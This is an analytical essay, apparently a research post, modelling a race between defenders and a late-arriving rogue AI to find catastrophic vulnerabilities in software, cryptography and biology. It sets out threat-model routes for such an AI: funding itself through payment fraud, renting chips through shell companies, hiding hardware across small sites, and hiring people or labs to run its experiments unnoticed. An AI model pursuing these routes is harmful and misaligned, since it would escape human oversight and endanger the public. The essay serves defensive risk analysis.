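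Some evidence suggests that AI models share blind spots. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had introduced or failed to remove a security flaw. The best model found 78 per cent of the flaws and the weakest 32 per cent. All eight missed the same 23 flaws, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. This overlap could come from shared training data, flaws that are hard for anyone to find, strict grading criteria or repeated mistakes by the AI judge, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

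In 68 per cent of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism from the one the judge was looking for. Defenders who base a repair on the wrong diagnosis may leave the vulnerability open, and a record that someone has checked the file may discourage others from checking it again.

Defenders can find some of the flaws their models miss by changing how they use those models. Yang and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5.5 inside a security tool from Anthropic, instead of the general coding tool they had used before. It completed the test on 22 of the 23 flaws that every model had missed and found six of them. These runs cost about ten times as much, and each successful report contained between 14 and 32 findings for somebody to check. A latecomer with a copy of the same model can also vary how it uses the model, but it has the resources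 to try fewer variations.

Human defenders and AI attackers may differ more in the bugs they find than two AIs do. In PROBE, no model found more than 21 per cent of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. At most 8 per cent of any model's reports matched one of those bugs, although human and AI judges considered about 85 per cent of the reports valid. Even within a single type of bug, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers may have known about some of the unmatched bugs and considered them unimportant. Still, defenders who rely on human judgement to decide what to repair could leave open many of the vulnerabilities that an AI would find. As in Christiano's answer to Wei Dai, defenders can run the kind of search they expect the latecomer to run, in addition to their own.

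### Human rediscovery and simultaneous discovery in science

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often different people found the same flaws before AI made dense search possible. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software and estimated that two or more people independently discovered 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, studied about 200 attack programs that exploited flaws unknown to the public when the programs were obtained. They estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7 per cent of these flaws in a year. On average, an attack program and the flaw it exploited lasted almost seven years.

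The estimates differ partly because Herr and his colleagues studied reported flaws, whereas RAND studied flaws that skilled attackers had chosen to keep. The RAND figure better fits a latecomer that already holds a vulnerability and waits to see whether anyone else finds it. Neither figure covers defenders with AI. The same-day duplicate reports that Linux maintainers now receive suggest a much higher rate, at least for easy flaws.

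A race to find catastrophic vulnerabilities would also involve biology and physics, where independent discovery is common too. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently, and Robert Merton later studied 264. In early 1939, teams in Paris and New York separately showed that splitting uranium releases the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs. Szilard, who worked on one of the New York experiments, had asked the French physicists not to publish, but they did. In 1970, Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently reported an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, in the same issue of *Nature*. AI laboratories have begun to produce such cases too. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

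These examples make it plausible that well-equipped defenders would make most of the discoveries that current science puts within a latecomer's reach. But they don't give a rediscovery rate, because the lists include only discoveries that people made more than once and don't count those that only one group made. The lists also leave out many near misses, because scientists often abandon a project when a rival publishes first.

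The percentages from software are a poor substitute for figures from biology. Everyone who examines a program can work from the same code, and a quick test can often settle whether an attack works. Biologists need samples, equipment and time, which the incumbents have and the latecomer mostly lacks, so a small search might find an even smaller share of what a large one finds than it does in software. But two groups could reach similar dangers through different organisms, and closing one route might leave the other open.

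New knowledge can also end a shared blind spot for everyone at once. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them for decades. In 1900, Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns both published results that matched his. If a catastrophic vulnerability becomes discoverable in this way after the latecomer appears, the defenders' earlier years of searching don't help them find it, and the latecomer's chance of finding it first returns to 1/(R + 1).

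## Computing power: what the latecomer has and what more of it buys

Nobody can observe the effort ratio, R, directly. The number of AI chips each side has is easier to estimate, but a search with 99 times as many chips may not go 99 times as fast.

### What a rogue AI could afford

The most detailed estimate of a rogue AI's resources dates from 2024, before models had most of their current abilities. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, asked whether an AI could earn money and buy hardware with no human in charge. One source of income they considered was fraud in which criminals email an employee, posing as a manager or supplier, to request a payment. With 5 per cent of that market, rogue AIs would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could rent chips through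 shell companies or buy gaming chips from shops, and hide the hardware by spreading it over many small sites. The researchers found no decisive barrier to any of this.

The figures are old, but the method still works. Suppose the latecomer earns $200 million a year and spends it all on renting H100s, a common data-centre chip, at $2 an hour each. It could run about 11,400 of them all year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, so the latecomer would have less than 0.1 per cent of the total. R would be about 1,300 if the defenders searched with all the rest, and about 13 if they searched with 1 per cent of the total.

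So R depends at least as much on what the defenders choose to do with their chips as on how many the latecomer gets. Few organisations would have to make that choice. In a 2025 study of large AI computing clusters, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that about 75 per cent of the computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China, and that companies owned about 80 per cent of it. These companies already have many other uses for it. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a researcher at the company's 90th percentile of use ran $23,000 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices. The latecomer's $200 million would pay for the agents of about 24 such researchers for a year.

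Some people expect rogue AIs to become much more numerous than this. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, has about 100,000 copies running by November 2026 and a million in early 2027. Most of them are trying to make money, and only 3 per cent of the first 100,000 have destructive goals. They lack the computing power to improve themselves much, so they remain well behind the systems in leading laboratories. The numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how a large rogue population could include few AIs searching for catastrophic vulnerabilities.

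The opposing view is that the world could deny a rogue AI access to most chips. Large purchases of computing power go through a limited number of sellers, who can check their customers even if governments struggle to stop online fraud. The more hardware a rogue AI runs, the easier it is to notice. Its position would probably worsen over time, because manufacturers and governments could control new chips more carefully than old ones.

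Large models also need a lot of hardware. A model with ten trillion weights takes up about 10 terabytes even when compressed, so it would need about 20 servers with eight H100s each. A rogue AI could link these servers over an ordinary data-centre network, but they might run at only a quarter of their full speed. An AI hiding on a few computers, like the one in the Washington exercise, would have to use a much smaller model or run very slowly.

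Neither argument shows that a rogue AI would be easy to eliminate completely. Millions of older chips are already in private hands, some countries might not enforce the rules, and a network of separate groups could survive the loss of several. A rogue AI seems unlikely to control 1 per cent of the world's chips if governments are trying to stop it, but it is much harder to rule out one with a few thousand chips.

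### Why 99 times the chips may not mean 99 times the discoveries

Doubling the number of researchers doesn't usually double the rate of discovery, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The economist Charles Jones accounted for this in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), where the rate of discovery rises with the number of researchers raised to a power between 0 and 1. If this exponent is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries only ten times as fast.

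If both sides' searches follow this rule, the effective value of R is R raised to the same power. The table shows the results for defenders with 99 times the latecomer's computing power.

| Returns exponent | Effective R | Risk if K = 1 | Risk if K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 31 | 3% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 24% | 94% |

At an exponent of 0.5, the defenders would need about 9,800 times the latecomer's computing power to search 99 times as fast.

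The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured it for a search for catastrophic vulnerabilities. The closest estimates come from economics. In 1993, Samuel Kortum cited estimates of between 0.1 and 0.6 for how strongly the number of patents rises with research spending. With 99 times the resources, that range gives an effective R between 1.6 and 16. But companies choose what to patent, and human researchers are harder to coordinate than copies of one AI, so the range may not apply here.

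A better-known result concerns a different kind of diminishing returns, in which discoveries become harder to make as a field advances. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This kind of slowdown affects both sides in a race, and the simple model already includes it, because the search slows when few vulnerabilities remain. The exponent should therefore cover only the losses from having many agents search at the same time, or the model would count the slowdown twice.

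Those losses depend on the task. A thousand agents looking for bugs can each take different files, so the exponent may be close to 1. Research in which each step depends on the last is much harder to divide. Suppose a discovery would take one agent 1,000 hours, 100 of which are steps that have to happen in order. If the other 900 hours of work divide perfectly, a latecomer with 100 agents needs 109 hours and defenders with 10,000 agents need just over 100, so having a hundred times as many agents saves the defenders about nine hours.

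The defenders can also use their extra agents to try many approaches at once, which helps when nobody knows which will work, and to investigate many possible dangers at the same time. If they have time to prepare, they can start the hundred hours of sequential work before the latecomer does.

AI companies' own research offers a little evidence about returns to scale. METR studied research at Anthropic and saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how far this applies to other kinds of research.

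### What a lag in capability means

The calculations so far treat the two sides' AI agents as equally capable. A latecomer might have an older model, perhaps one that anyone can download. A late rogue AI is more likely to be six months behind everyone else than six months ahead, which was the case Kokotajlo worried about.

METR's time horizons give some idea of how much a six-month lag matters. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task that an AI agent should complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that pace, the horizon grows about threefold in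 six months and tenfold in a year. If the leading model's horizon is 27 hours, a model six months behind has a horizon of about 8.5 hours, and one a year behind, about 2.7 hours.

The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time is off by 10 per cent, a year's lag means that the horizons differ by a factor of between 8 and 13.

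A model with ten times the horizon doesn't necessarily make discoveries ten times as fast. METR (2026) explains that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work by itself, and that AI agents usually finish a task much faster than people do. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can take over, since the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for software, and one model that could do hours of programming had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee.

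Results on actual research look less impressive than those on the benchmark. OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of its internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, models improve more slowly at real research than the horizons suggest, and being a year late puts the latecomer behind by less than a factor of ten.

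The lag probably matters most where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by automatically marking their work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also tried to design new AI evaluations in METR's latest tests, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Looking for flaws in software is mostly work that a computer can check, while deciding which obscure branch of science might contain a catastrophic vulnerability is closer to designing evaluations.

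### Can more copies make up for a weaker model?

Whether a weaker model can compensate by making more attempts depends on its chance of success each time. Suppose, to simplify METR's curve, that an agent's odds of completing a task equal its horizon divided by the task's length. For a 270-hour task, a model with a 27-hour horizon has odds of 1 to 10, or a 9 per cent chance. A model a year behind has odds of 1 to 100, or about 1 per cent. The weaker model would need about nine attempts for every one by the stronger model, assuming its attempts are independent and it can recognise a correct answer.

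On these assumptions, a one-year lag in the latecomer's model can cancel out the defenders' diminishing returns to parallel search. With 99 times the computing power and an exponent of 0.5, the defenders have an effective R of 10. If each of their agents is also ten times as likely to succeed, R rises to about 100, and the risk with ten vulnerabilities falls from 62 per cent back to 10 per cent. But if the latecomer's model is a year ahead instead, the effective R falls to 1, and the latecomer has an even chance of finding each vulnerability first.

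The calculation is least reliable for very hard tasks. METR fits a simple curve that doesn't estimate the top and bottom separately, so the small chances of success at the bottom come largely from the curve's shape. A model that lacks a necessary idea may have no chance, and a million copies would then be no better than one. Cheap models can find some software flaws if they make several attempts. Other flaws have been found by a stronger model, while weaker models failed every time they tried. If a catastrophic vulnerability is of the second kind, the latecomer's lag protects the world from it while the lag lasts, and the defenders can use that time to find and fix the vulnerability.

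A latecomer can avoid starting behind by stealing the best model, but it would then have to keep up. If it can't train a better one, the stolen model's horizon falls to a third of the leading model's after six months and a tenth after a year. The leaders may also be speeding up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from its own AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

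Leading companies also have unreleased models that are stronger than anything the public can use. These models give defenders an advantage over a latecomer that starts from a public model, but only if the companies use them to search for vulnerabilities or give other defenders access to them. A hospital or power company that relies on public models may have no advantage.

### How a late arrival benefits from cheaper computing

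The later a rogue AI appears, the less money it needs to reach a given level of ability. Chips get cheaper, and developers learn to get the same performance from less computing. Using data on models from 2012 to 2023, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months. A latecomer can also avoid the cost of training altogether by downloading the weights of an open model.

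Suppose all this makes a given search four times cheaper every year. A search that costs $10 billion today would cost about $156 million in three years, which a latecomer earning $200 million a year could afford. The defenders' costs fall just as quickly, so R stays the same. The defenders can run the search during those three years, before the latecomer can afford it, but they have to know which search to run.

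Cheaper computing also reduces the value of a long head start. If the defenders' search gets four times faster every year, most of the searching they have done is recent. A three-year head start equals about eight and a half months of searching at their speed when the latecomer appears, and a ten-year head start equals barely more. But early work on slow tasks, such as installing air filters, keeps its value.

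### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI used an unusually large group of AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in finite time. The agents proved that it can, even when the outside force is smooth.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had worked throughout, that would be about 100 years of agent time. Another model then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. The work on the problem produced about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and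 write. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that an OpenAI researcher put the cost at several million dollars.

At $5 million a run, a latecomer with $200 million a year could pay for 40 searches of this size each year. Getting the model would therefore be a bigger obstacle than money. OpenAI had not released the model, which it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

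The result shows that a very large group of agents can make progress together on one hard problem. It doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered, because OpenAI didn't report running 100 or 1,000 of them on the same problem. Nearly 100 agents had earlier taken about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. But OpenAI considered that problem easier, so comparing the two runs can't give a returns exponent.

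Several other things changed during the search. After the Euler result, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that result to build on and switched them to a better version of the model. Its staff also had an AI tool collect each group's most useful insights and pass them to the others. One researcher compared the staff's role to that of a bumblebee carrying pollen, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Without this exchange, many of the agents might have repeated each other's work, as Jones's model predicts. A latecomer could coordinate its agents in the same way, but the extra messages between its hidden sites could help the authorities find them.

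The agents also had a good starting point in an unusual method that two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent years developing for problems of this kind. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's work relied heavily on it. The method was public, so a latecomer could have used it too.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had reached a related result first, with a much smaller effort. By August 22, they had used AI models to produce a computer-checked proof about the Euler equations with an outside force. OpenAI started its own search on September 1, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, and had its Navier–Stokes proof on September 5. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI or its agents may have benefited from the pair's work. OpenAI denies seeing that work, though it can't rule out that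 anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

OpenAI had far more computing power than Buckmaster and Alpöge, but that gave it no advantage on this problem until it started looking, after which it needed only four days. Defenders who wait for a similar hint about a catastrophic vulnerability may not get one until the latecomer exploits the vulnerability.

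## Physical experiments: which discoveries can be made by reasoning alone

OpenAI's agents could solve the Navier–Stokes problem in four days because the work needed only computers, with no cells to grow, instruments to build or samples to wait for. A late rogue AI with a few thousand chips could attempt similar work on a smaller scale, but it couldn't do much biology or materials science without a laboratory.

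### Which fields need a laboratory

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought expects AI to speed up research most in fields that can progress through reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. It expects smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. The table applies a similar division to the race.

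| Field | What a discovery needs | Is a latecomer without a laboratory in the race? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and cryptography | Reasoning, and a computer to check the result | Yes |
| Software | A copy of the program and a computer to run it on | Yes, for programs it can obtain |
| Theoretical physics and chemistry | Calculation, then measurements to see whether the theory applies | Only for the calculations |
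| Biology | Living material, equipment and repeated trials | Only through other people or published data |
| Materials and new weapons | Samples, instruments and prototypes | Only through other people or published data |

The earlier calculations apply unchanged to mathematics, cryptography and software. The weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 are mathematical, so a latecomer with a good enough model might have found them on rented chips. In biology and weapons research, R is much larger because it has to include laboratory work as well as computing power.

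With ten vulnerabilities and R at 99, the latecomer had about a 10 per cent chance of reaching at least one first. If R stays at 99 for two that reasoning alone can reveal, but rises to 9,999 for the other eight because the latecomer has hardly any laboratory time, its chance falls to about 2 per cent. Nearly all of that comes from the two that need no experiments. It isn't clear how many vulnerabilities that can be found by reasoning alone would be civilisation-scale, since the damage from a software flaw is limited by what the machines and institutions that depend on the software can do.

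### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with many processors, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If laboratory time makes up a share f of a project and the rest goes n times faster, the whole project goes

1/(f + (1 − f)/n)

times faster. Take a project that needs 80 weeks of thinking and 20 weeks in the laboratory. Thinking 100 times faster cuts the 80 weeks to less than one, but the project still takes almost 21 weeks, so it goes only 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking couldn't make it more than five times faster.

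The time that experiments take also limits the defenders' lead. If both sides had equal laboratories, defenders who thought 99 times as fast as the latecomer would finish this project less than five times as fast. But the latecomer has to find somebody else to do its experiments. If this makes the experiments take ten times as long, the latecomer needs 280 weeks to finish the project, and the defenders are about 13 times as fast.

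Slow experiments also make a head start last longer. Better AI quickly surpasses years of earlier computer searches, but it can't make cells grow much faster. If a discovery takes 20 consecutive three-week experiments, a rogue AI that starts a year after the defenders will finish about a year after them unless it needs fewer experiments.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists five limits on what extra intelligence can achieve: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. In biology, growing cells can take days or weeks and animal experiments can take months, and the data are often too noisy to isolate the effect a researcher cares about. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts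 that superintelligence would help them much without a bigger accelerator.

Laws and other rules restrict the defenders more than a rogue AI, which could skip every safety review if it had somewhere to run experiments.

Amodei still thinks that enough talented AI researchers could make biology's most important discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his reasons is that people often overlook good ideas for years. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. A late rogue AI might find an overlooked danger in the same way, by reading published papers. Confirming the danger would be harder because it could require laboratory experiments, as CRISPR gene editing did.

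A commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei's essay imagines AIs that are faster than the best humans but not radically smarter. Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine because limits other than intelligence will eventually determine the speed of progress.

### Replacing experiments with thought

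The number of experiments a discovery needs depends partly on who designs them. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists ways a very capable AI could manage with fewer. It could realise that existing observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test, combine many tests into one, or build a device that works whichever theory is true. Engineers already adapt in this way, testing software constantly because tests are cheap and preparing space probes very carefully because mistakes are expensive.

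The website's main example is Einstein's theory of general relativity, which explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't, before astronomers first tested it on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919. Einstein had very precise measurements that astronomers had built up over generations, and his theory left little room for adjustment. Biologists rarely have data that precise or theories that hard to adjust.

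Forethought makes a similar argument about research as a whole. If experiments became the bottleneck, people could spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the best ones, reuse old data, run simulations, and eventually build robots to do the laboratory work. To allow for the bottleneck, Forethought assumes that research effort must grow ten times as much as would otherwise be necessary, and still concludes that AI will probably deliver a century of technological progress in a decade. Most of the remedies require laboratories, money and staff, so they help the incumbents far more than a latecomer, which has only theory, simulations and old data.

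Two tests from October 2026 measured how well AI reasons. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web access, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation, and 46 without it. Several times, the physicists thought Astra was wrong, then found errors in their own solutions.

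Most agents did about as well without the web, so they had probably memorised much of the physics literature. A latecomer with a strong model would therefore know a great deal of published science without looking it up. A latecomer that had to use a downloadable model would be worse off, because the two that Chandra and colleagues tested solved only 27 and 21 of the problems with web access.

All 50 problems were well defined and solvable with known methods. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents haven't yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by themselves, and think that people still have to choose the questions. A calculation also shows only what a theory implies. It can take an experiment to find out whether the theory describes a particular material or organism.

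The other test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), measured how well AI chooses experiments. It gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. They proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments, with up to 40 hours on one H100 chip per attempt. Compared with the best human attempt at each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score.

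More thinking between experiments may save time too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, think while it would otherwise have been idle, its efficiency rose by 38 per cent, though this could be chance. They also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, because nobody needs to run an experiment whose result they can already predict. The best models closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows.

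If AI could cut laboratory time by the same proportion as it cut computing time in TasteVal, the 20 laboratory weeks in the earlier project would shrink to fewer than nine. Thinking 100 times faster would then make the whole project more than ten times faster, instead of 4.8 times.

But TasteVal's experiments all ran on a computer, which scored them quickly and precisely. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency roughly halved, although with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant. The best human experts began by measuring how much their results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Failing to repeat experiments would be a serious weakness in biology, where many uncontrolled factors affect the results.

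A newer benchmark from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Jack Clark describes in his newsletter, is closer to physical research. An AI agent designs heating experiments to measure a material's thermal properties, and has to cope with a simulator whose physics may be wrong. The agent must also give a range for each answer, so testers can check how well it estimates its own uncertainty.

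Robots can already carry out some experiments. In 2023, a team in Berkeley reported that its AI-guided laboratory had made dozens of new materials in 17 days. Other chemists then argued that the automated analysis had misidentified many of them and that none was new. As such laboratories improve, they will shorten the incumbents' experiments, but will help a latecomer only if it has access to one.

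### Could an AI design molecular machines without trial and error?

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a discovery that AI might make mostly by reasoning is molecular machinery. In his scenario, a superintelligence designs tiny machines on a computer, has a laboratory make the first parts, and uses each generation of machines to build a better one. If this is possible, a late rogue AI would need very little laboratory time.

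*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that molecular machines must be possible because living things are full of them. Algae are microscopic solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day. Evolution can only make small changes to what already exists, so an intelligent designer should be able to do much better. This is good evidence that molecular machines can exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could design new ones without testing them.

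*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a 2023 forum post by a computational physicist, describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group made up almost entirely of theorists. In the early 2000s, the group planned to build machines out of diamond-like material, one molecule at a time, and hoped to have commercial factories by 2030. In one simulation, a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface failed four times out of five. In a later simulation, the tool worked every time.

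The only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Imaging the surface's atoms was so difficult that only one group had ever managed it, and without an image nobody could tell whether the tool had worked. The team switched to silicon and operated a tiny mechanical switch, but nobody in the project placed the carbon atoms on diamond.

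A specialist, or an AI that had read the specialist's papers, might have foreseen the problem but would still have needed a way to solve it. Several models can fit the same published data but make different predictions about a new structure, and only a new measurement can show which is right.

The post's guess is that factories of this kind are at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they are possible at all. Commenters objected that the post says little about superintelligence, and that an attacker might not need diamond machines if altered living organisms would do. Both objections are fair. The guess assumes no explosive growth in AI's abilities, and AI has improved enormously since 2023. But a better model doesn't remove the need to prepare samples and find out why the last attempt failed.

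The dispute is hard to settle because estimates are lacking. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but almost nobody has worked out how difficult particular technologies would be for it to develop. It proposes choosing one technology, making explicit assumptions about the AI, and estimating the time and resources the AI would need. Such work can succeed, as it did in 1903 when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Defenders could use the same method to estimate the minimum laboratory time each possible danger would require, and so which ones a late rogue AI could realistically pursue.

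### Getting somebody else to do the experiments

A latecomer without a laboratory could hire people, pay companies to do laboratory work, or rely on published data. Published data are the safest option because downloading a paper attracts no attention. But they include only what other people chose to measure, and a latecomer can't repeat an experiment to check the result.

Hiring people or companies leaves payments, deliveries and records, and anyone involved may become suspicious. Companies that make DNA may also screen their orders. Trial and error raises the risk of exposure because it takes many transactions. At an illustrative 2 per cent chance of exposure per transaction, the latecomer has a 36 per cent chance of staying hidden through 50 transactions and less than a 2 per cent chance through 200. The chance of staying hidden falls quickly at any similar rate.

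A latecomer could try to disguise its experiments as harmless research. The forum post *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that this wouldn't work quickly, because most of what an AI would need to learn is specific to the machines it wants to build, so it couldn't learn it from unrelated experiments. An accomplice who already runs a laboratory would be a bigger problem for the defenders, since they could order supplies without seeming unusual. Any of these routes would expose the latecomer only if somebody were watching. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* says people would have a very good chance of detecting such a project "if we bother to look".

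### When looking for a danger creates it

The defenders have laboratories, but they can't safely use them to investigate everything. They can test a software patch by attacking it, but they can't release a deadly microbe to see whether hospitals could cope. They may have to test with harmless substitutes, which makes it harder to know how many of their fixes would fail. Experiments also carry the risk of an accident like Castle Bravo, and an attacker can learn things from them that it couldn't have discovered without a laboratory.

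Bostrom calls true information that can cause harm when it spreads an information hazard. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that biological information increasingly worries security experts more than biological materials do, and that existing safeguards handle information poorly. They use three cases:

- In 2001, Australian researchers who were looking for a way to control mice reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus much deadlier.
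- In 2011, two teams altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets. A US advisory board asked journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012.
- In 2013, researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin because they knew of no antidote. Other scientists later found that an existing antidote worked, and the secrecy may have delayed this reassuring result.

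Lewis and colleagues recommend that scientists try to anticipate hazards before they start work, consider how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage. The second recommendation is especially important with a late rogue AI, which may be good at using information but unable to produce it.

Suppose a late rogue AI has a 1 per cent chance of discovering a particular vulnerability by itself, because the discovery takes experiments. If defenders investigate, they will close the vulnerability in time unless the details reach the AI first, and there is a 5 per cent chance of that. Investigating then raises the risk from 1 to 5 per cent. If the AI instead had a 50 per cent chance of finding the vulnerability by reasoning alone, investigating would cut the risk from 50 to 5 per cent. The case for searching is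 therefore strongest in software and cryptography, where the AI is most likely to make discoveries without experiments.

They would also have to agree on what to keep secret. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) warns that a single well-meaning scientist can release dangerous information that nobody can take back. If 100 laboratories know about a danger and each has a 1 per cent chance of deciding to publish, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. The article deliberately omits citations in one passage because even links to hazards that are already public make them easier to find. It recommends that scientists seek advice before they begin risky work, but current incentives discourage them from doing so because they fear that rivals will publish first.

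Scientists disagree about whether to search wild animals for viruses that might cause the next pandemic. In 2021, the US government's aid agency began a $125 million programme called DEEP VZN to do this, but ended it in 2023 after scientists and officials raised safety concerns. Supporters of virus hunting say that knowing which viruses are dangerous would let people develop vaccines early and watch the places where infections are most likely. Critics reply that very few animal viruses spread among people, that collecting and studying them can infect researchers, and that a list of the most dangerous ones would help anyone who wanted to start a pandemic.

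The calculation above supports the critics if only laboratory work could show a latecomer which viruses to use. But it leaves out natural pandemics, which give the defenders a separate reason to look for dangerous viruses. Some critics would rather spend the money on monitoring people who live or work close to animals, because this can detect a new infection early without anyone having to identify the most dangerous viruses in advance.

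## From discovery to closing: delay, backlog and leaks

Knowing which animal virus could start a pandemic protects nobody until people have been vaccinated against it. The calculations so far assumed that defenders close each vulnerability the moment they find it. In reality, they have to design a remedy, test it and get people to adopt it, and the rogue AI can keep searching in the meantime.

### Adding a delay to the race

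Call the closing delay τ, and let a be the latecomer's rate of finding any particular vulnerability, so that it needs 1/a years on average. To be safe from that vulnerability, the defenders have to find it first, which happens with probability R/(R + 1). The latecomer then has to miss it for another τ years. Under random search, the latecomer is no closer to a discovery after years of failure than it was at the start, so it misses the vulnerability throughout the delay with probability e^(−aτ). The defenders need both things to happen for all K vulnerabilities. The latecomer therefore gets at least one with probability

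1 − ((R/(R + 1)) · e^(−aτ))^K

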